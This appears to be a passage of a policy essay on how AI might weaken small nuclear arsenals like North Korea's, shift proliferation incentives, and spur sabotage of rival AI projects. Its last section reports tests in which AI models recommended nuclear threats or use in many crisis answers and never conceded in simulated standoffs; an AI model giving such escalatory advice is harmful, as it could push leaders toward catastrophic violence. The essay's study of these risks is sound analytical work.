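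Shared weaknesses may matter more for a small state, which probably has fewer kinds of weapon and fewer backup networks. Generous and colleagues advise the United States to prepare many different ways to retaliate. North Korea could do the same on a smaller scale by giving some crews separate orders and keeping them off the main network.

Dropping the independence assumption can also favor the weak state. If there is a 5 percent chance that it has a usable weapon the attacker knows nothing about, the risk of retaliation is at least 5 percent, however well the attack on the known weapons goes. More computing power does not help much if the attacker has no data on the hidden weapon. Hiding a weapon also has a drawback for the weak state, since someone outside the normal chain of command would need the authority to fire it.

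### How large a lead, and how fast

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe several ways AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. It might find hidden weapons, guide fast autonomous weapons to launchers and command posts, or give leaders advice that makes war more likely. But they doubt that the first country to build human-level AI would dominate the rest. That country might need a large lead to do so, and a rival could catch up by stealing its models or delay it by sabotaging its data centres.

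That doubt applies more to China than to North Korea. North Korean hackers might steal a model, but the country would have few chips to run it on and little industry to build the model's designs. So a lead too small to threaten China could still be overwhelming against North Korea.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence is most at risk if AI improves faster than threatened states can adapt. Rivals would see new satellites and interceptors years before these were ready, but they might get no warning of software that got more out of existing data. Adapting can be slow even for a rich country. Generous and colleagues note that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Nets and dummy launchers take much less time, so a weak state is not always slower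 to respond.

Generous and colleagues also worry about attacks that nobody can trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks, because a state cannot retaliate without knowing who attacked it. This might protect the attacker if the target has several enemies, but a government whose one obvious enemy is the United States would probably blame Washington anyway, perhaps wrongly.

Researchers also disagree about how much damage an attacker would accept. Winter-Levy describes a common view among academics that destroying 90 percent of an enemy's weapons is useless if the rest can still devastate the attacker. American policy has long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Under either view, an attacker has reason to be cautious against Russia, because even a successful strike could leave dozens of warheads. But destroying 99 percent of North Korea's 60 weapons would leave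 fewer than one on average, so a leader who shares the American assumption might be tempted to strike.

### Why a small force would fail first

North Korea is easier to disarm than Russia or China for several reasons. China has about ten times as many warheads and 80 times as much territory, and it has missile submarines at sea. North Korea has no early-warning satellites, so the first warheads might land before its leaders knew they were coming. A missile defence that Russia could easily overwhelm might stop the few long-range missiles North Korea had left after a first strike. Deterrence between the great powers could therefore last long after North Korea's had begun to fail.

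A country with its first few bombs would be even more vulnerable. An attacker facing five weapons could have a 1 in 250 chance of missing each one and stay within the 2 percent limit, or a 1 in 25 chance if its defences stopped 90 percent of the survivors. If AI improves tracking, a new nuclear state would need a larger force to be safe, so it would remain open to attack for longer while building it.

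Fearon uses North Korea to argue that a large lead in AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed one, provided that some of the weapons can survive a first strike. But AI might threaten the survival of an arsenal as small as North Korea's. And some of the countermeasures Fearon suggests, such as hiding weapons in remote orbits, are meant for technologically advanced states.

North Korea's ability to strike South Korea with shorter-range missiles and artillery would be harder to remove than its ability to strike the United States. AI might therefore make the United States safer from retaliation years before it made South Korea safer, and the two governments could disagree even more about using force.

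### Trusting a system that nobody has tested

Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. Operators could test an AI system by having it locate launchers they had already located by other means. But to be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than one in 3,000, they would need about 9,000 independent trials without a miss. North Korea has only a few hundred launchers to test it on, and their crews would behave differently in a war than during the tests.

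Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. Suppose the system's estimated chance of a successful strike is 99.9 percent, but the president thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the system is wrong in some basic way and that retaliation would follow. The risk of retaliation is then at least 5 percent, however high the system's estimate. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when only the Americans had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

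Leaders sometimes act on intelligence they cannot verify, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Iraq could not retaliate with a nuclear weapon, so a mistake there could do much less harm than one made in attacking a nuclear-armed state. But a president who had watched AI solve other problems that once seemed impossible might trust it more than the evidence about missile launchers justified.

The weak state cannot test the system either. A RAND working group warned that better AI could convince countries that their weapons were vulnerable, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. A government with only a few dozen weapons would find that fear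 harder to dismiss.

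## Would weak states facing an AI-dominant state seek the bomb or give it up?

Weak states would have less reason to build small nuclear arsenals if an AI-dominant state, one with a large military lead thanks to AI, could find and destroy them. But the same lead would leave states without nuclear weapons more exposed to drones, cyberattacks and attempts to kill their leaders, which would give them more reason to want the bomb.

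The earlier worked example can be used to compare these effects. In it, a weak state gets 10 a period without nuclear weapons and 40 with them, and a programme takes one period and costs 100. Let u be the state's share per period while unarmed and a its share per period once armed. Staying unarmed for ever is worth 10u today, and building is worth u − 100 + 9a. The state therefore gains by building if a − u is greater than 100 ÷ 9, or about 11.

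| Effect of AI | Share unarmed | Share armed | Gain from arming, before costs | Worth the cost of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 270 | Yes |
| Weakens the bomb | 10 | 20 | 90 | No |
| Weakens the bomb and the unarmed state | 0 | 20 | 180 | Yes |
| Weakens only the unarmed state | 0 | 40 | 360 | Yes |
| Makes the bomb useless | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

A weak state will not pay for a bomb if AI halves what the bomb can secure and changes nothing else, but it will build one if AI would also leave it with nothing if it stayed unarmed.

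AI will probably make states without nuclear weapons more vulnerable before it threatens existing nuclear arsenals. Better drones and targeting help an attacker even if they fail one time in ten, but a disarming strike on a force like North Korea's must destroy nearly every weapon. Demand for the bomb could therefore rise at first and fall later, if it falls at all.

AI could also reduce the value of an arsenal without disabling it. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that nuclear states don't use or threaten nuclear weapons in proxy wars, so the side with better AI could expect to win such wars. They are thinking mainly of the United States losing an AI race to China. A weak state in the same position would lose influence over its neighbours but keep its protection against invasion, which is usually what it most wanted from the weapons.

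A state that already has the bomb faces a different choice, because it has already paid to develop the weapon. North Korea, for example, would gain from keeping its weapons as long as they were worth more than their upkeep. AI could therefore discourage states from starting nuclear programmes without leading nuclear-armed states to disarm.

Whatever a weak state gained by arming, the dominant state would lose. In the case where AI weakens both the bomb and the unarmed state, that amount is 180, so the dominant state would attack a nuclear programme if it expected to lose 150 in the war. AI would probably reduce its war losses too. AI might therefore increase the number of states that want the bomb and reduce the number that can get it.

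### A rush to arm

Suppose the bomb keeps its full value until the AI lead is complete, and from then on armed and unarmed states fare equally badly. If six periods remain, the weak state spends one period building the bomb and gains 30 in each of the other five. Those gains are worth about 111 today, so building is worthwhile. If the state waits one period, it gains from the bomb in only four periods. Those gains are worth about 93, and building is no longer worthwhile. A government that expects such a deadline therefore has reason to build only if it can start early enough.

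The dominant state may become more patient if it is confident that AI will make the bomb useless. It then loses 111 from the bomb instead of 270, so it would rather wait than fight a war in which it would lose 150. If it instead expects AI to weaken only unarmed states, it would lose 360 from the bomb and has more reason to strike while the programme is unfinished. It would also strike in the six-period example if AI had already reduced its loss from war below 111.

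Nobody knows the deadline, or whether there will be one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) stresses that a mistaken belief could be enough to cause a war. It discusses a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get one's way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. Rivals may doubt that this is possible, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that Washington would use it to destroy them. A government that gave each of these a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would see a 12.5 percent risk of being destroyed, which might be enough to justify a nuclear programme.

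Patell and Guest worry mostly about rivals attacking the United States before it becomes dominant. A weak state without nuclear weapons would bring on the war it feared by attacking, so it is more likely to hurry to build a bomb. Some governments may also expect the American lead to be temporary, in which case an arsenal would only have to survive until others caught up.

Monteiro's theory covers only part of this range, because it does not apply once a dominant state becomes a hegemon. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could give one state that much control. Under a hegemon, a weak state might want the bomb as much as ever but could not start a programme without the hegemon's permission. Any small arsenals that survived would be one obstacle to hegemony, since the dominant state could not safely coerce their owners.

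### Hiding a programme from better detectors

A weak state could escape preventive attack by keeping its nuclear programme secret. AI could replace some of the expertise that a programme needs and make it easier to conceal, but it could also help inspectors and spies search satellite images, trade records and sensor data. Allison and Herzog (2025) model this contest between hiding and detection in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

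Allison and Herzog give one score to technology that helps a state build nuclear weapons in secret and another to detection. The secrecy score starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The detection score starts at 50 and rises in jumps, by 5 points in the third year and 4 in the seventh, because governments have tended to upgrade detection after a crisis. A programme has a roughly even chance of escaping detection when the scores are equal, and a 90 percent chance when the secrecy score is far higher.

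They assume one attempt every 20 years on average, partly by giving ten technically advanced countries a 0.5 percent chance each of trying in any year. In some versions the rate rises as hiding gets easier, to as much as four times that level. Others add a "moonshot", a large early investment that raises the detection score by 12, 10 and 10 points in the first, third and sixth years and makes detection more sensitive to a lead. The results are the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years:

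| Growth of technology that helps hiding | Ordinary detection | With moonshot | Ordinary detection, more attempts if hiding is easy | With moonshot, more attempts if hiding is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Doubles every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Doubles every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection works well if AI improves moderately. If AI improves very fast, they think governments would do more good by restricting the technology or giving states less reason to want the bomb. They present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast.

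Its assumptions produce much of the result. Hiding can reach a score of 120, while detection ends the decade at 59, or 82 with the moonshot, so fast growth always favours the hiding side. With one attempt every 20 years and a 10 percent minimum chance of detection, the highest possible result is 36 percent, and the fastest scenario reaches 33 percent. By Allison and Herzog's own formula, raising the minimum to 15 percent would reduce the expected number of undetected attempts in the fast scenarios by only about 6 percent, not by half as they write.

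In the model, detectors also get only one chance to catch each attempt, but a real programme has to stay hidden for years. If detectors had a 10 percent chance of catching it each year, a five-year programme would escape detection only 59 percent of the time. An undetected attempt may still fail. AI can speed up design work, but a state must still produce fissile material, which usually takes large facilities. Allison and Herzog acknowledge a more optimistic view, similar to Hymans's argument about bad management, that states struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes.

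The results may apply least to a state facing an AI-dominant enemy. Allison and Herzog expect detection to lag because inspectors work through slow, underfunded institutions while companies improve general-purpose AI for profit. But an AI-dominant state's intelligence agencies would have the best models and a strong motive to use them quickly, while a weak state might have to rely on models that others release.

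Even a modest improvement in states' ability to hide nuclear programmes could be dangerous if AI also lowers the cost of war, because the dominant state would then attack on weaker suspicion. In the earlier calculation about hidden programmes, if AI cut the cost of war to 27, a 10 percent suspicion would be enough for the dominant state to attack. States without a programme would then gain less from not having one, unless AI also helped them prove it.

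### Larger arsenals and automatic launch

A nuclear state could try to keep its deterrent by building more weapons. If a first strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each weapon, going from 60 weapons to 300 raises the chance that at least one survives from 45 to 95 percent. At North Korea's estimated rate of production, building the extra 240 would take between 13 and 34 years. Hiding a few weapons separately would be quicker, but it would mean trusting more people to guard and fire them.

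Automatic launch would be quicker still. Goldstein and Salib expect that a threatened state might give more officers authority to fire, or build a "dead hand" that launches unless someone keeps cancelling the order. Either measure would help against an attack on the leadership, but not if the attacker had already destroyed the weapons or could intercept them, so neither can replace an arsenal that survives.

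*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that automating nuclear threats can also make them more credible, because it leaves people less control. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The other two are Israel and North Korea, and North Korea's 2022 law already provides for an automatic strike.

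A government that fears attack may accept a risk of accidents that a secure one would reject. Suppose an automatic system reduces the yearly chance of an attack from 3 percent to 1 percent but adds a 1 percent chance of firing by mistake. If either event would destroy the government, its total risk falls from 3 percent to 2 percent. A government that faced only a 1 percent chance of attack would gain nothing, even if the system prevented every attack. Other countries would suffer much of the harm from a mistake, and the weak state has little reason to take that harm into account.

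Goldstein and Salib describe an even more desperate threat, in which a weak state hides a stockpile and promises to detonate it in place. Missile defence could not stop this, and they suggest that enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter. But nuclear winter depends mainly on smoke from burning cities, so a few dozen explosions in a remote place would probably not cause one.

Weak states might also turn to biological weapons, since some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite warn that AI could help states invent new ones. These weapons would still be unpredictable and awkward to reveal, and the AI-dominant state might be better at developing vaccines and tracing the source of an attack. AI may make biological weapons deadlier without making them much better at deterring a particular enemy.

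### Accommodation and rival patrons

A weak state could instead give in and ask for a share of the benefits. AI might reduce the share that the dominant state has to offer. In the earlier example, a permanent share of 27 was enough to keep the weak state from building. If AI has cut the armed share to 20 and the unarmed share to 0, building is worth only 80, and a permanent share of 8 is enough. A dominant state made much richer by AI could easily provide that.

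The weak state still has to believe the promise of payment. If disarming destroys its ability to build a bomb and each later period carries a 20 percent chance that payment stops for good, it needs 22.4 a period, more than it would get with a bomb. Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI could make the promise harder to believe. Penalties that seem large today might look trivial to a country with overwhelming power, and leaders who mean well today might change or lose office. They still think partial reassurance could work on a rival that is unsure how dangerous the United States will become.

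The content of the promise matters too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a pledge by leading states not to develop technology that would undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. This would protect nuclear states and perhaps their allies, but it would give an unprotected state a new reason to acquire nuclear weapons. The paper also discusses a pledge not to deploy powerful non-nuclear weapons that threaten others, which would avoid this problem because it would also cover states without nuclear weapons.

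Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, advises middle powers to secure access to the best AI and build factories and robots that the leading country will need. It also advises them to keep a nuclear second strike as leverage and to seek a superintelligence that would refuse to crush them. Much of this advice suits Britain or France better than an isolated enemy of Washington, which has less to trade and is not invited to help shape American AI.

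An isolated state might turn to a rival AI power, most obviously China, for protection. China could supply models, air defences and warning of an attack, though it currently has few AI chips to spare. A reliable Chinese guarantee would make the state want a bomb less, but a weaker one might only shield its nuclear programme, as partial protection did for Pakistan and Israel. If the weaker guarantee raised the unarmed share from 0 to 5 while the armed share stayed at 20, the gain from arming would be 135, so building a bomb would still be worthwhile.

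If China could protect its clients this well, the United States would not be fully AI-dominant. A weak state's decision to seek a patron therefore depends, like its decision to seek a bomb, on how complete the American lead is.

### Threatening the AI projects

States could also try to stop a rival from gaining the lead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no superpower would let another turn AI into lasting dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects, escalating from covert interference to cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. One proposed trigger for sabotage is an AI workforce that designs its own successors without human help.

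*Refining MAIM*, an essay from the AI safety institute MIRI, objects that this trigger comes too late and would be hard to see from abroad. AI already does part of the research, and its share can grow gradually without any obvious moment to act. The essay also argues that sabotage would delay a project without ending it. In the war games its author had seen, the United States and China slowed each other's AI through sabotage but never halted it. To do more, a state would have to threaten targets outside AI, which would carry a greater risk of war.

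AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar point about watching a rival's progress. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim might not know whom to blame or be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that their scheme requires neither assigning blame nor retaliating, because a state would disrupt the project before it became a threat. They expect the dangerous phase to last months or years, leaving time to act, and hope the threat of sabotage would lead rivals to accept inspections.

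That reply deals with retaliation better than with detection, since a state must recognise a threat before disrupting it. The scheme could also break down if companies protected their projects well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if hacking and other sabotage stopped working, states would be left with only missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

The proposal is mainly about superpowers, and weak states have fewer options. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their best models. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads to deter retaliation, but a state without nuclear weapons that attacked American data centres would invite a war it would lose.

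Nuclear weapons might therefore become more attractive as protection for a sabotage campaign. Sabotage could also extend the time in which a bomb is useful. In the example with a deadline, delaying the AI lead by one period makes the bomb useful for five periods instead of four, which is enough to make building it worthwhile. But each act of sabotage would also give the dominant state a new reason to attack before the bomb was ready.

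### Advice from AI models

Governments may ask AI models for advice on these choices. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 invented scenarios, varying which real country was seeking advice. When the question was whether a country such as Iran, Ukraine or South Korea should pursue nuclear weapons, each model advised against it in at least 99 percent of its answers.

The same models gave less cautious advice to states that already had the bomb. In crisis scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or, less often, nuclear use in 31 percent of answers to North Korea, compared with 10 percent to the United States. The difference may partly reflect real military doctrines, and the test had no correct answers or human experts' answers for comparison. The advice was also unstable. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis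 questions.

Payne had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 simulated crises. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever made a concession or withdrew. Deadlines changed their behaviour greatly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a time limit. A government that thinks it has a few years to build a bomb would be asking a model for advice under similar time pressure, though Payne's games did not include a weak state or a decision to start a weapons programme.

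These models are older than the best ones now available, and their answers do not predict what governments will do. A weak state might also distrust advice against the bomb from a model built in the country it fears.
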